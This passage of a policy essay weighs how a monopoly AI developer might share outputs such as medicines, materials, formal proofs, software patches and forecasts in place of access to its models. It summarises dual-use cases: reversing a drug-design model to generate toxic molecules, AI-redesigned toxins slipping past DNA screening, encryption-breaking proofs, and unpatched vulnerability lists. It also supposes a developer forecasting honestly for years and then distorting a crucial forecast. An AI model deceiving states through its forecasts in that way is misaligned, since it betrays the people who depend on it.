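If the monopoly developer promised in a treaty to share a certain number of discoveries each year, it could keep that promise by publishing predictions that take almost no resources to make. It could do so in good faith, since DeepMind's researchers no doubt believed in their 2.2 million crystals. A better promise would count something closer to the benefit, such as drug candidates that the developer had taken through phase 2 trials, or materials that independent laboratories had made and found useful. These are harder to deliver, and a cautious developer might refuse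 to guarantee them, but states would at least learn from the refusal how uncertain the offer was.

### From a medicine to a library of designs

New drugs and materials can also help people do harm, and how much depends on the form in which the developer shares them.

In 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues at a small American drug company described an experiment with a model they normally used to design medicines. The model predicted how toxic each molecule would be, so chemists could avoid the dangerous ones. When the researchers set it to favour toxicity instead, it generated thousands of molecules within hours, including some known chemical weapons, though they did not make any of the molecules.

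The experiment is somewhat less alarming than it sounds, because a prediction of toxicity may be wrong, and anyone who wanted to use such a molecule would still need the ingredients, a way to make it and a way to spread it. States with chemical weapons programmes have also had plenty of poisons already. But avoiding harm takes the same knowledge as causing it, so the developer couldn't remove the danger by training its model only on harmless work.

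Output-only sharing deals with this danger quite well, because a recipient who doesn't have the model can't reverse its objective. A finished medicine would reveal little. Chemists can work out the molecule in a pill, and regulators would want to know it anyway, but they would learn about only one substance, which trials had found acceptably safe. An ordinary medicine would do well on nearly all of the five questions for judging an output.

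If the developer published a library of a million molecules with the predicted effects of each, chemists would want it to include the toxic ones, since knowing which molecules are poisonous saves them time. But someone looking for a poison could search the same library for the most toxic molecules. The developer could leave out the toxic molecules and the predicted effects, but the library would then be less useful for research, and a large one might still be used to train another model to design molecules.

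A medicine is the safest thing to share because it reveals the least, and it helps the most states. It is also the most expensive for the developer, which must pay for the trials and the factories. A library costs almost nothing to publish, so a developer short of money would be tempted to publish one, even though it carries more risk and mainly helps states that have laboratories.

### Keeping dangerous data under managed access

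Some designs fall in between, because scientists need to examine them but the public doesn't. Bruce Wittmann and colleagues produced designs of this kind for a study published in *Science* in 2025. Companies that make DNA to order often screen orders by comparing them with the genes for known toxins and dangerous viruses. Working only on computers, the researchers used AI to redesign harmful proteins so that they had quite different sequences but might still work. They found that screening software missed many of the redesigned versions.

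Before publishing, the researchers told the people who run the screening and worked with them on repairs. The repaired software caught far more of the designs, though not all. This worked because the defenders were a small group who could update their software quickly.

The researchers also had to decide what to do with the designs. Other scientists needed them to check the results and improve the screening, but the designs would also show an attacker what could get past it. The team gave the sensitive data and code to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit organisation, which reviews requests for access. Applicants have to say who they are and what they intend to do, and stricter conditions apply to the more dangerous material.

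Officials had wanted a similar arrangement for the bird flu papers in 2012 but failed to set one up in time. The later success suggests that managed access is practical when the authors, the journal and an independent organisation agree on it before publication. The later case was also easier, because the restricted files were useful mainly to a few specialists and readers could understand the main finding without them. In the bird flu case, health laboratories in many countries had urgently wanted the details of the mutations.

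A monopoly developer could use the same arrangement for its drug and protein libraries. It could also send its new protein designs to DNA companies in advance, so that their software would recognise dangerous proteins related to a harmless design. But the developer may find it harder to refuse a member state's health ministry than a suspicious stranger. If it refuses only some members, they will reasonably ask whether they are getting what the treaty promised.

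### Materials with military uses

For materials, the developer could start from existing export controls. The US Commerce Control List has a category for special materials, chemicals, microorganisms and toxins, and another for nuclear materials. The controlled items include certain very strong steels and carbon fibres, which can go into aircraft and sports equipment but also into missiles or centrifuges for enriching uranium.

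Controls that describe performance work better here than controls that name substances. A new high-strength alloy won't be on a list of named alloys, but a rule covering any metal above a certain strength will apply as soon as the developer's AI proposes it. The developer could check the predicted properties of every new material against these limits and hold back any material that exceeds them for human review. However, an AI system might find a material that is useful in weapons for a reason no regulator had considered, and this check would miss it if its predicted properties were within the limits.

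Most predicted crystals are nowhere near these limits. Even GNoME's plutonium compounds are little worry, because a predicted crystal structure doesn't help anyone get the plutonium they would need for a bomb. The risk is greater with a complete recipe, including the temperatures, times and additives that turn a promising compound into a strong, reliable part. Both industry and a missile programme would value that recipe much more than the crystal structure. The developer could ship finished parts instead, as with medicines, but a state can cut up and test a metal part and measure what is in it, so the recipe would stay secret only for a while.

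## Mathematical proofs and software repairs

A mathematical proof is finished once the AI has written it, and a software repair only needs installing, whereas a new alloy or drug may need years of laboratory work before anyone benefits. Proofs and repairs also cost nothing to copy. Recipients can often check them on their own computers, which matters to a government that doesn't fully trust the monopoly developer.

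### How a computer checks a proof

Mathematicians normally write proofs in prose and symbols, and skip the steps that an expert can fill in. Other experts check the proof, which can take months, and sometimes miss mistakes. A *formal proof* leaves nothing out. Its author writes the theorem and the argument in a programming language designed for proofs, and a computer checks that each step follows from earlier ones.

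Lean is one such language. A Lean file might begin by stating that *a* + *b* = *b* + *a* for all whole numbers *a* and *b*. The author then gives an argument, and Lean breaks it into elementary steps. A small program called the *kernel* accepts a step only if it follows, by fixed logical rules, from the axioms, the definitions and the theorems it has already accepted.

An author can write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, and Lean will treat the step as proved, so anyone checking the file looks for that word. Quartz (2026) reported that it appeared nowhere in the Lean files for ten results that OpenAI released in August 2026. An author could also add an extra axiom, but Lean can list every axiom that a proof relies on.

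The kernel applies the same rules no matter who wrote the proof. One project in Reservoir, the catalogue of Lean packages, accepts contributions from AI agents because even a hostile agent can't get a false proof past the kernel. A government could likewise check the monopoly developer's proofs at home, without using the model or relying on anyone's assurance that they are correct.

However, the kernel doesn't check whether the theorem is the one people wanted. For example, subtracting natural numbers in Lean never gives an answer below zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. Someone who forgets this can write a statement that looks like a famous problem but is much easier. An expert still has to read the statement and the definitions behind it.

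Checking the formal statement is usually far less work than reading the proof. One of OpenAI's recent results concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the paper on this result is 199 pages long, while the formal statement takes nine lines and uses the standard Lean library's definition of the function. An outsider has already replicated the check.

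A correct formal proof can also come with a paper that gives a different argument. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, along with a Lean version. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof didn't match the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. So the theorem is probably true, but no computer has checked the argument that people read in the paper.

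### The 722 manuscripts

The closest thing so far to output-only sharing happened on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published mathematical results from a model it hadn't released. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) counts 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, in fields from geometry to computer science. OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Leech and colleagues say OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%.

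This is only partly a case of sharing an AI's results instead of the AI. OpenAI says in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it is working to release the model responsibly, so mathematicians can expect access eventually. They also had other strong models in the meantime. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) mentions that mathematicians had just solved five open problems with the help of Meta's Muse Spark, through an ordinary chat window.

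About 42% of the main results came with a complete Lean proof, and roughly 216 did not. OpenAI warned that results without formal proofs could contain errors, and within a day it took down three of the papers. A plus or minus sign was wrong, which broke the reasoning in one of them and a construction that the other two needed. OpenAI also revised 14 more. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says OpenAI found these problems in an internal audit. Leech and colleagues point out that repairs like these are normal in frontier mathematics.

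Such errors do more harm when results build on each other. One manuscript addresses the long-open question of whether a single algorithm could decide if any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. The proof relies on two other new results from the same release, and nobody had confirmed either of them when Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after publication.

Nobody seems to have published a count of how many results outsiders have checked since. The few available reports suggest that progress is slow. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and Lean expert at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts connected with his field. He thought seven were relevant, and only one of those had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements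 matched the original problems, so even the 42% needed some human work.

The model used about as much computing power per result as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service. If an expert needed a month to check each of the 216 main results without Lean proofs, checking them all would take 18 years of expert time. Expert attention is the complementary asset here, as trials are for drugs. A monopoly developer could save a lot of expert time by publishing the formally proved results first, as Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thinks OpenAI should have done.

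### What mathematicians made of the results

Many mathematicians complained that they couldn't understand the papers. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock*, Melissa Lee of Monash University says a senior colleague tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and told her that, as a journal editor, he would have put it straight in the bin. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University would probably have deleted some of the texts if a stranger had emailed them to him, but that Michael Douglas of Harvard said the day of publication began a new era for mathematics and mathematical physics.

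A Lean proof establishes that a theorem is true, but mathematicians also want to know why, partly so they can use the idea elsewhere. If they had the model, they could ask it to explain a confusing step or try the method on a simpler case.

OpenAI also withheld most information about how the model had worked, publishing summaries of the reasoning for only ten results. Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, wants OpenAI to also publish the thousands of problems the model failed to solve. This seems reasonable, because a list of failures would help mathematicians see where their own effort is still most useful and judge how impressive the successes are.

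The harshest response came from the Association for Human Mathematics, a group of about 750 mathematicians who pledge not to work with commercial AI companies. "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done," it said in a statement reported by The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*. The group would object to AI mathematics under almost any arrangement, so its reaction is weak evidence of how other recipients would feel. The same newspaper reports a milder response from the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, an independent panel that OpenAI consulted. The panel warned that research on private internal models could create a two-tier system in which the companies get ahead of everyone else. States might make the same complaint about a monopoly, on a larger scale.

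Someone who can only commission results may also have to reveal unfinished ideas to get them. Two mathematicians who had been working on Navier–Stokes, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this. A monopoly developer would face similar suspicions whenever its AI solved a problem that a recipient had recently asked about, so it would need records that outsiders could inspect.

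Mathematicians have begun to use some of the results. Leech and colleagues link to a follow-up paper on the zeta function result, and four other manuscripts in the release cite it. An earlier result, from May 2026, disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI says in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that this disproof had inspired further work by August. A programmer who uses the name plby has published a formal proof of it in *Erdos90*.

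These uses are all in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Leech and colleagues see no practical use for the zeta function result, since it only provides deterministic versions of certain algorithms whose randomized versions are already fast. A government probably wouldn't give up much military or economic power for theorems like this. They are still worth sharing, because the developer loses very little by sharing them and most are harmless.

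### Proofs that could break encryption

According to the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra helped lower a bound on gaps between primes to 186 in September 2026. This means there are infinitely many pairs of primes no more than 186 apart. It is hard to imagine anyone using this result to do harm.

By contrast, a fast way to factor large numbers would let anyone who had it read messages protected by RSA, a widely used encryption method. RSA relies on the fact that computers can multiply two enormous primes in an instant, but nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the product. Anyone with a fast method could also forge digital signatures, including some of those that computers use to check that a software update is genuine.

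The danger depends on what the proof shows. A proof that no fast method exists would be reassuring. A proof that one exists, without saying what it is, would be what Bostrom calls an idea hazard. A proof that contains the method would let codebreakers use it. Formal checking makes this last kind of proof more dangerous, because a thief could be confident that it was correct.

OpenAI has published one claim that sounds as if it might belong in the dangerous group, a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis announced on 26 October 2026. The hypothesis concerns problems that require choosing yes or no for many variables so that every condition in a long list holds. It implies that the time needed to solve the hardest of these problems grows exponentially with the number of variables. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI's model produced a purported algorithm whose running time grows more slowly.

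Searching for an encryption key can be written as a problem of this kind, so the announcement might alarm someone responsible for a country's codes. But Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката* points out that a disproof wouldn't automatically give faster algorithms for practical tasks. An algorithm's running time can grow more slowly in theory and still be too long at any size people care about. A reviewer deciding whether to release such a proof would have to estimate how long the algorithm takes on real keys and whether someone could improve it.

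Three experts on computational complexity, two of whom helped formulate the hypothesis in 1999, are coordinating the checks. At their request, OpenAI published the proof and a Lean version immediately. Immediate publication is good practice for ordinary mathematics but would be disastrous for a result that did break deployed encryption.

AI systems can already find weaknesses in cryptography. The programmer Willison (2026) mentions that Anthropic spent $100,000 finding some with its restricted model Claude Mythos Preview. A monopoly developer with much better AI should expect to find more, perhaps while working on something else.

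### Proving a result without revealing it

Suppose the developer finds a way to break a common form of encryption. Publishing the method would let anyone use it, but saying nothing would leave states relying on encryption that someone else may eventually break. The developer could announce the danger without revealing the method, but a government might suspect a bluff, and replacing encryption across a country is expensive.

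One solution is a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces someone that a claim is true while revealing nothing else. For example, you could convince a colour-blind friend that two balls, which look identical to her, have different colours. She holds one in each hand, puts them behind her back, and either swaps them or doesn't. When she shows them again, you say whether she swapped them. If the balls were identical, you could only guess, and after repeating this twenty times, the chance that you had guessed correctly every time would be less than one in a million. Your friend is then convinced that the colours differ, but still doesn't know which colour each ball is.

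Cryptographers can similarly prove that a computer program ran correctly on secret data and gave a certain answer, without revealing the data.

Google's Quantum AI group used this technique in March 2026. The group had designed a more efficient *circuit*, or sequence of operations, that a future quantum computer could use to break elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects Bitcoin and much else. Google concluded that an early machine of the right type might break a key in as little as nine minutes, according to Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026). Bloomberg's *Google Paper Warns Crypto on Quantum Risk Ahead of 2029 Timeline* (2026) notes that the researchers didn't indicate that such a machine exists.

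Google had previously published its work on quantum codebreaking in full. This time it published estimates of how large a computer the attack would need, but withheld the circuit and gave a zero-knowledge proof that it had one. *What Google's Quantum Paper Means for Crypto*, by Succinct, whose software generated the proof, quotes the researchers' fear that adversaries might turn detailed blueprints into weapons. Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* adds that unsupported claims about such attacks can also damage public confidence, so announcing the attack without proof would have been a poor alternative. Symbolic Software (2026), a cryptography firm, called the approach reasonable in principle for a problem with no good precedent.

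Such a proof gives other states a credible warning and some time to move to *post-quantum* encryption before a suitable machine exists. This encryption uses problems that quantum computers aren't known to solve quickly. The proof doesn't reveal the circuit or the ideas behind it. Other states have to judge for themselves anything the proof doesn't cover, such as when someone will build the machine. The nine-minute figure depends on assumptions about hardware as well as on the circuit.

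The code Google used to create its proof had bugs that made it possible to prove false claims. Two weeks after Google's announcement, engineers at the security company Trail of Bits used these bugs to produce a zero-knowledge proof that appeared to beat Google's result on every measure, although they had no better circuit. Google fixed the code, and Trail of Bits says the scientific claims are unaffected. But a state would want its own experts to examine the code before it relied on such a proof from a monopoly developer.

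Secrecy also delayed others for less time than Google might have hoped. By 2 June, others had reproduced the hidden circuits and improved on them, according to PostQuantum's *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026). Knowing that a circuit of a certain size existed presumably helped them. A monopoly developer's secrets might last longer, but probably not for decades.

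A fast factoring method for ordinary computers would be a harder case than Google's because the developer could use it immediately, without waiting for a new machine. All governments would learn from a zero-knowledge proof that an international body, or whoever controlled it, could read some of their secrets. Changing the encryption wouldn't protect messages that someone had already intercepted and stored. States would reasonably want to know who had seen the method and whether the developer had used it, but they couldn't learn either from the proof.

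Withholding a proof without any such evidence is even worse for recipients. On 26 October, OpenAI claimed that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework used in particle physics. The company is keeping the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee sensibly wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it. Until then, everyone else has only the company's word. If the model had also produced a formal proof, OpenAI could in principle give a zero-knowledge proof that it had one.

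### Why a repair points to the flaw

A *vulnerability* is a mistake in software that lets someone make the software do things its owner wouldn't allow, such as revealing private files. Programmers fix it by changing the code and sending out the new version, often called a patch. People can compare the new version with the old one to find roughly where the mistake was. Anyone who hasn't installed the patch still has that mistake in their software.

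A repair can therefore help one recipient and endanger another. Suppose two countries each have 1,600 hospitals using the same program, and attackers need four weeks to work out the flaw from the patch. In one country, half of the unpatched hospitals install the patch each week, so 100 are still vulnerable when the attacks begin. In the other, it takes eight weeks for half of them to install it, so about 1,130 are still vulnerable at that point.

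The slower country might have been better off if the developer had kept quiet, but only if nobody else would have found the flaw. That assumption is risky when several companies have capable AI. It would be somewhat safer under a monopoly, so the developer could risk giving slow recipients a head start. The developer might send repairs privately to hospitals and power companies before publishing them, although the details would probably leak if there were enough recipients in enough countries.

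Patching a phone is easy because it happens automatically. Patching a medical scanner or a power station's control system is much harder, because it may run old software that nobody maintains and its operators can't simply switch it off for an afternoon. Poorer countries tend to have more old equipment and fewer people to look after it. As with drugs, the same free output is worth more to some states than to others, though here the gap between when they benefit could be days or months instead of decades.

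### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic tried sharing some of the benefits of a model that it considered too dangerous to release. *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026) describes Claude Mythos Preview as a general-purpose model. Anthropic thought it was so good at finding vulnerabilities that the software industry needed time to prepare. It had already found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools.

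The programme's partners had access to the model and could use it on their own code, while everyone else received only its outputs, as safer versions of the software they already used.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that the company and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. The table gives separate figures for open-source software, whose code anyone can read and use. The top two figures come from Build Fast with AI's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's results, and the bottom two from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association.

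| Vulnerabilities in open-source software, by 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Flagged by the model | 23,019 |
| Of these, probably high or critical severity | 6,202 |
| Reported to the people who maintain the software | 1,596 |
| Confirmed as repaired | 97 |

Independent security firms examined 1,752 of the model's reports and confirmed that 90.6% described real flaws. But only about 6% of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers had a confirmed repair. Anthropic says progress is now limited by how quickly people can verify, report and fix flaws, rather than how quickly anyone can find them. Many open-source programs depend on a few volunteers, who can't deal with hundreds of reports at once.

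The count of 97 probably makes the repair effort look worse than it was. The programme was only about six weeks old. Mozilla also fixed 271 flaws found by the model in a single version of its Firefox browser, so the figures can't all measure the same thing. The security expert Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, finds the low number of repairs strange. He criticises Anthropic for refusing to release the details and disputes the common belief that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. If he is right about Mythos, restricting it gave defenders less of a head start than Anthropic supposed.

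Anthropic later expanded the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, and said it would shift its support towards reporting flaws, fixing them and distributing the repairs. Even if the partners came from 30 countries, more than 150 others would have had no organisation in the programme. Anthropic's announcement also refers to millions of vulnerable organisations and developers, to whom it offers Claude Security, a product that searches for flaws using Anthropic's publicly available models.

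Organisations outside the programme still benefit when someone repairs a browser or operating system they use. But they receive no repairs for software that only they use, such as a country's tax system or the program that runs its railways, because no partner has a reason to examine it.

A monopoly developer could accept commissions for this work, but a state would have to send it the code. That would show a foreign body how the state's most important systems work and where they are weak. Governments might agree to this for hospital software but refuse for military software. The developer could instead run the model on guarded machines inside the country, but that would come close to giving the state access to the model.

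A state might also worry that the repair contains a hidden way in for the developer. Formal proof could help, because a programmer can write down what a program should do and prove in a language like Lean that the code does it. Researchers proved in 2009 that the core of a small operating system called seL4 matched its specification. This took years of work, which capable AI might greatly reduce. The state would still have to read the specification carefully, as with any theorem, because a proof based on a specification that didn't mention secrecy wouldn't rule out a leak.

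Until all the repairs are ready, the developer holds a list of usable weaknesses in other people's computers. In the Glasswing figures, about 1,500 reported flaws had no confirmed repair, and thousands more had not reached the maintainers. If an international monopoly held such a list, thieves would be tempted to steal it, and perhaps so would the monopoly's more powerful members. The developer could limit the danger by searching for flaws only about as fast as people can fix them and deleting each flaw's details once the repair is in place.

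## Forecasts

Forecasts go out of date quickly, unlike a software repair, which stays useful for as long as people run the program. A forecast of next week's rain is worthless in two weeks. To share forecasts, a monopoly developer would have to run a service indefinitely, collecting new data and sending out new predictions every day or week. If the developer cut off a state that relied on the service, the state would soon lose most of the benefit, much as it would if it lost access to satellite navigation. The developer could also apply pressure quietly by sending a state's forecasts a few days late or making them slightly less accurate, and the state might take months to notice.

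### How to judge a forecast

A *probabilistic* forecast gives the chance of an event, such as a 70% chance of rain on Tuesday. A forecaster is *calibrated* if the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other percentages. Calibrated forecasts aren't necessarily useful. In a place where it rains on half of all days, someone who says 50% every day is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be rainy.

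The *Brier score* also rewards telling wet days from dry ones. For each forecast, you take the difference between the stated probability and what happened (1 if it rained, 0 if it didn't) and square it. The score is the average of these squares, so lower is better.

Suppose it rains on five days out of ten. A forecaster who always says 50% is off by 0.5 every time and scores 0.25. A second forecaster says 80% on five of the days, and it rains on four of them. She says 20% on the other five, and it rains on one. Eight of her forecasts are off by 0.2 and two by 0.8, so her score is (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) ÷ 10 = 0.16, which is 36% better. She also has no reason to exaggerate, because if she believes the chance of rain is 70%, she can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so and a worse score of 0.30 by saying 100%.

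A government could use such scores to judge the developer's record, but it couldn't check a new forecast in advance the way it can check a formal proof. It wouldn't learn much from a single result either. If the developer gives a drought a 20% chance and the drought comes, the forecast may still have been good.

Track records also take a long time to build for rare events. Suppose the events that the developer calls 80% likely happen only 60% of the time. Out of five such forecasts, at least four would still come true about a third of the time. Daily weather forecasts would expose this bias within months, but wars and government defaults are too rare to expose it quickly. A developer that wanted to deceive a state could also forecast honestly for years and then distort a crucial one.

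### Monsoon forecasts for 38 million farmers

In 2025 India's agriculture ministry texted farmers AI-based forecasts of when the monsoon would start in their area. The messages went to 38,845,214 farmers in 13 states, according to IANS's *Govt deploys AI tools to improve crop productivity, farmer livelihoods*, which reports a minister's written answer to parliament. The timing matters because farmers who sow after the first showers can lose the crop if a long dry spell follows.

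*Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026) explains that the forecasts combined two AI weather models with 124 years of Indian rainfall records. One model came from Google and the other from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental body. The messages gave probabilities because farmers' circumstances differ. A 30% chance that the first rains are a false start may be too high for a family that lives off its crop but acceptable to one that earns a wage.

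The researchers tested the forecasts against what farmers could already work out for themselves. In one area, the historical dates alone give a 9% chance that the rains will start in the week after 26 June. A farmer who knows that the rains have not arrived by 26 June should put the chance at 42%, so a model is useful to that farmer only if it improves on the 42% estimate.

Beyond one week ahead, the AI models failed this test when used alone, but the combined forecast passed. For 2000–2024, its Brier score for the coming week was about 15% better than that of the farmers' presumed expectations, and it kept a smaller advantage at four weeks. The 2025 monsoon was a hard case because it reached mainland India eight days early and then stalled for more than two weeks, but the forecasts predicted the pause.

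Some forecasts arrived too late. The researchers divided the country into squares about 200 kilometres across, and in seven of them the rains had started, by the study's definition, before the first message went out.

IANS reports that the ministry later surveyed farmers by telephone in Madhya Pradesh and Bihar and found that 31–52% had adjusted their planting decisions, mainly how they prepared the land and when they sowed. Aitken's team would consider such changes a better measure than one year's profits, because a cautious farmer may respond to a good forecast by buying drought-resistant seed that yields less in most years. But the survey had no comparison group, and some of these farmers would presumably have changed their plans anyway.

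PxD's *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India* describes a randomised comparison in the state of Odisha. PxD is a non-profit that helped to design the messages. Farmers in 57 randomly chosen districts called blocks got voice calls as well as texts, while those in 61 others got only texts. Both groups had the forecast, so the comparison measures what the calls add.

The best evidence that farmers respond to forecasts comes from an earlier randomised trial in India. According to J-PAL, a research network that specialises in such trials, farmers who got a long-range forecast revised their expectations for the season, changed their investments to match, and were better off as a result.

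Michael Kremer, a Nobel laureate in economics, helps to lead the forecasting project. In the University of Chicago Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth's *Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers adapt to climate change*, he says it probably generated over $100 for farmers for every dollar the government spent. He isn't neutral, but the claim is more plausible than it sounds. Innovation Commission's *Weather Forecasts* (2025) puts the cost of sending the forecasts below half a US cent per farmer, or less than $200,000 in total. If that were the only cost, an average gain of 50 cents per farmer would be enough to reach that return.

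The programme is good evidence for the value of forecasts, but it relied on open models rather than on sharing output alone. The Chicago institute says the team tested seven models on nearly 60 past monsoon seasons and could then adapt the best ones because they were open. In 2026 the India Meteorological Department launched its own AI-based service, which covers 3,196 blocks and issues a forecast every Wednesday, according to Business Standard's *IMD launches two AI-enabled monsoon forecast models for first time in India* (2026). Under output-only sharing, India would have had to send the developer its rainfall records and keep asking for the results.

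### Flood warnings and open weather data

Google's Flood Hub is closer to the kind of service a monopoly developer might run. Google Research says the site is free and updated daily, with forecasts up to seven days ahead for river floods and 24 hours ahead for urban flash floods. The river forecasts cover 2 billion people in more than 150 countries, according to Google's *Groundsource*. To train the flash-flood model, Google used its Gemini AI to find 2.6 million past floods in public reports.

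Many governments have nothing comparable. Google Research's *Protecting cities with AI-driven flash flood forecasting* says that fewer than half of developing countries have access to a warning system that covers several kinds of hazard. But the figure of 2 billion counts everyone living where Google makes forecasts, including people who may not receive a warning or have somewhere safe to go.

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which has 23 member states and 12 co-operating states, offers a precedent for an international body sharing its forecasts with everyone. For years it restricted the use of much of its data, but on 1 October 2025 it opened its whole catalogue of current forecasts (ECMWF, 2025). Anyone may now reuse them for any purpose if they credit the source. A version with a resolution of 25 kilometres is free to download. Users who need the full data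 may have to pay for delivery, because the files are very large and change constantly.

ECMWF's members still get more than outsiders do. They help to run the organisation and can use a share of its supercomputers, including the chips for training AI models. So although ECMWF gives its outputs to the whole world, the states that pay for it also expect some access to the means of producing them.

### AI forecasters against people

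Until recently, the best human forecasters were clearly better than AI at predicting politics and economics. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professional forecasters at Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, outscored AI systems in all four quarters from mid-2024 to mid-2025. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) said the professionals were still ahead but projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027.

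On 5 September 2026 an AI system won a Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting tournament, for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI systems also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The questions included the price of oil and whether any American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres. Jeffrey Liang built the winning system in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars, and beat four start-ups that had raised over $15 million between them.

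The people who enter the cup are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and its questions cover only about the next four months. ForecastBench, a continuing test, offers a more direct comparison because it includes predictions from *superforecasters*, people with exceptional forecasting records. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

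The institute acknowledges that it last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* calls this a comparison with a frozen baseline, though Good Judgment has a financial interest in the answer because it sells human forecasts.

Another objection concerns questions taken from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price implies a probability. ForecastBench shows this price to the forecasters. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, calculated that 442 of them did worse than the price and that none reliably did better. The superforecasters didn't reliably beat it either. A government could look up the market price for such questions for free, so AI forecasts would be worth most to it where no good market exists.

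There is also less evidence about conditional forecasts, which governments need when choosing a policy because they predict what would happen if it were adopted. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI about a year earlier, the AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts consulted for the article expected gradual improvement but thought that AI was still behind top superforecasters. Conditional forecasts are also harder to score. If a government asks what would happen after a tax rise and then doesn't raise taxes, nobody finds out whether the forecast was good.

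### Harvests, bonds and mobilisation

A harvest forecast does well on the five questions for judging whether an output is dangerous. It reveals no method, and a government that learns in May that its wheat crop will fail can arrange imports before people go hungry. Forecasts are somewhat dangerous in bulk, because a hostile exporter could use a complete set to see which countries it could pressure.

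A forecast's value depends partly on who else has it, whereas a vaccine works at least as well if the neighbouring country has it too. If one importer knows about a coming shortage, it can buy grain cheaply, but once every importer knows, the price rises. Hindustan Times reports that a founder of the forecasting start-up Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million on a prediction market in seven months. He could do this only because other people's estimates were worse. Hedge funds have been the quickest to buy AI forecasts, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*.

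A forecast that a government will fail to repay its bonds can help cause the default. Suppose the government must borrow $10 billion for a year, and lenders, who would lose everything in a default, want an average return of 5% after allowing for that risk. If they think the chance of default is 2%, they will charge about 7% interest. If a published forecast convinces them that the chance is 10%, they will charge about 17%, and the government will owe almost $1 billion more, which makes default more likely. There may even be two forecasts that would each be accurate if published, so that the chance of default is 2% if the developer publishes 2%, and 30% if it publishes 30%. The developer would then determine the chance of default by choosing which forecast to publish.

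People can react to a forecast in ways that make it wrong, whereas a prediction doesn't change how a protein folds. If the developer gives a famine a 90% chance and food aid then prevents it, the forecast gets a very poor Brier score of 0.81, although it may have saved thousands of lives. A developer that cared too much about its accuracy record would have a reason to understate such risks.

In the most dangerous of these cases, a government asks how its neighbour would respond if the government called up 100,000 reservists. A government considering an attack may be held back most by not knowing whether the other side will fight, and the forecast would help to remove that uncertainty. The same forecast could prevent a war by showing that the neighbour would resist. The developer can't know in advance which effect the forecast will have, and I expect few treaty members would accept the risk.

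The question is also sensitive because the developer learns from it that the government is considering mobilising. Commissioning other outputs can expose secrets too, such as the code of a tax system that needs repair, but this question exposes a decision the government hasn't yet made. If the neighbour then asks whether it is likely to be attacked, the developer must either use what it learned and leak one member's plans to another, or ignore it and knowingly give a worse forecast about the neighbour's survival.

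### Publishing every forecast to everyone

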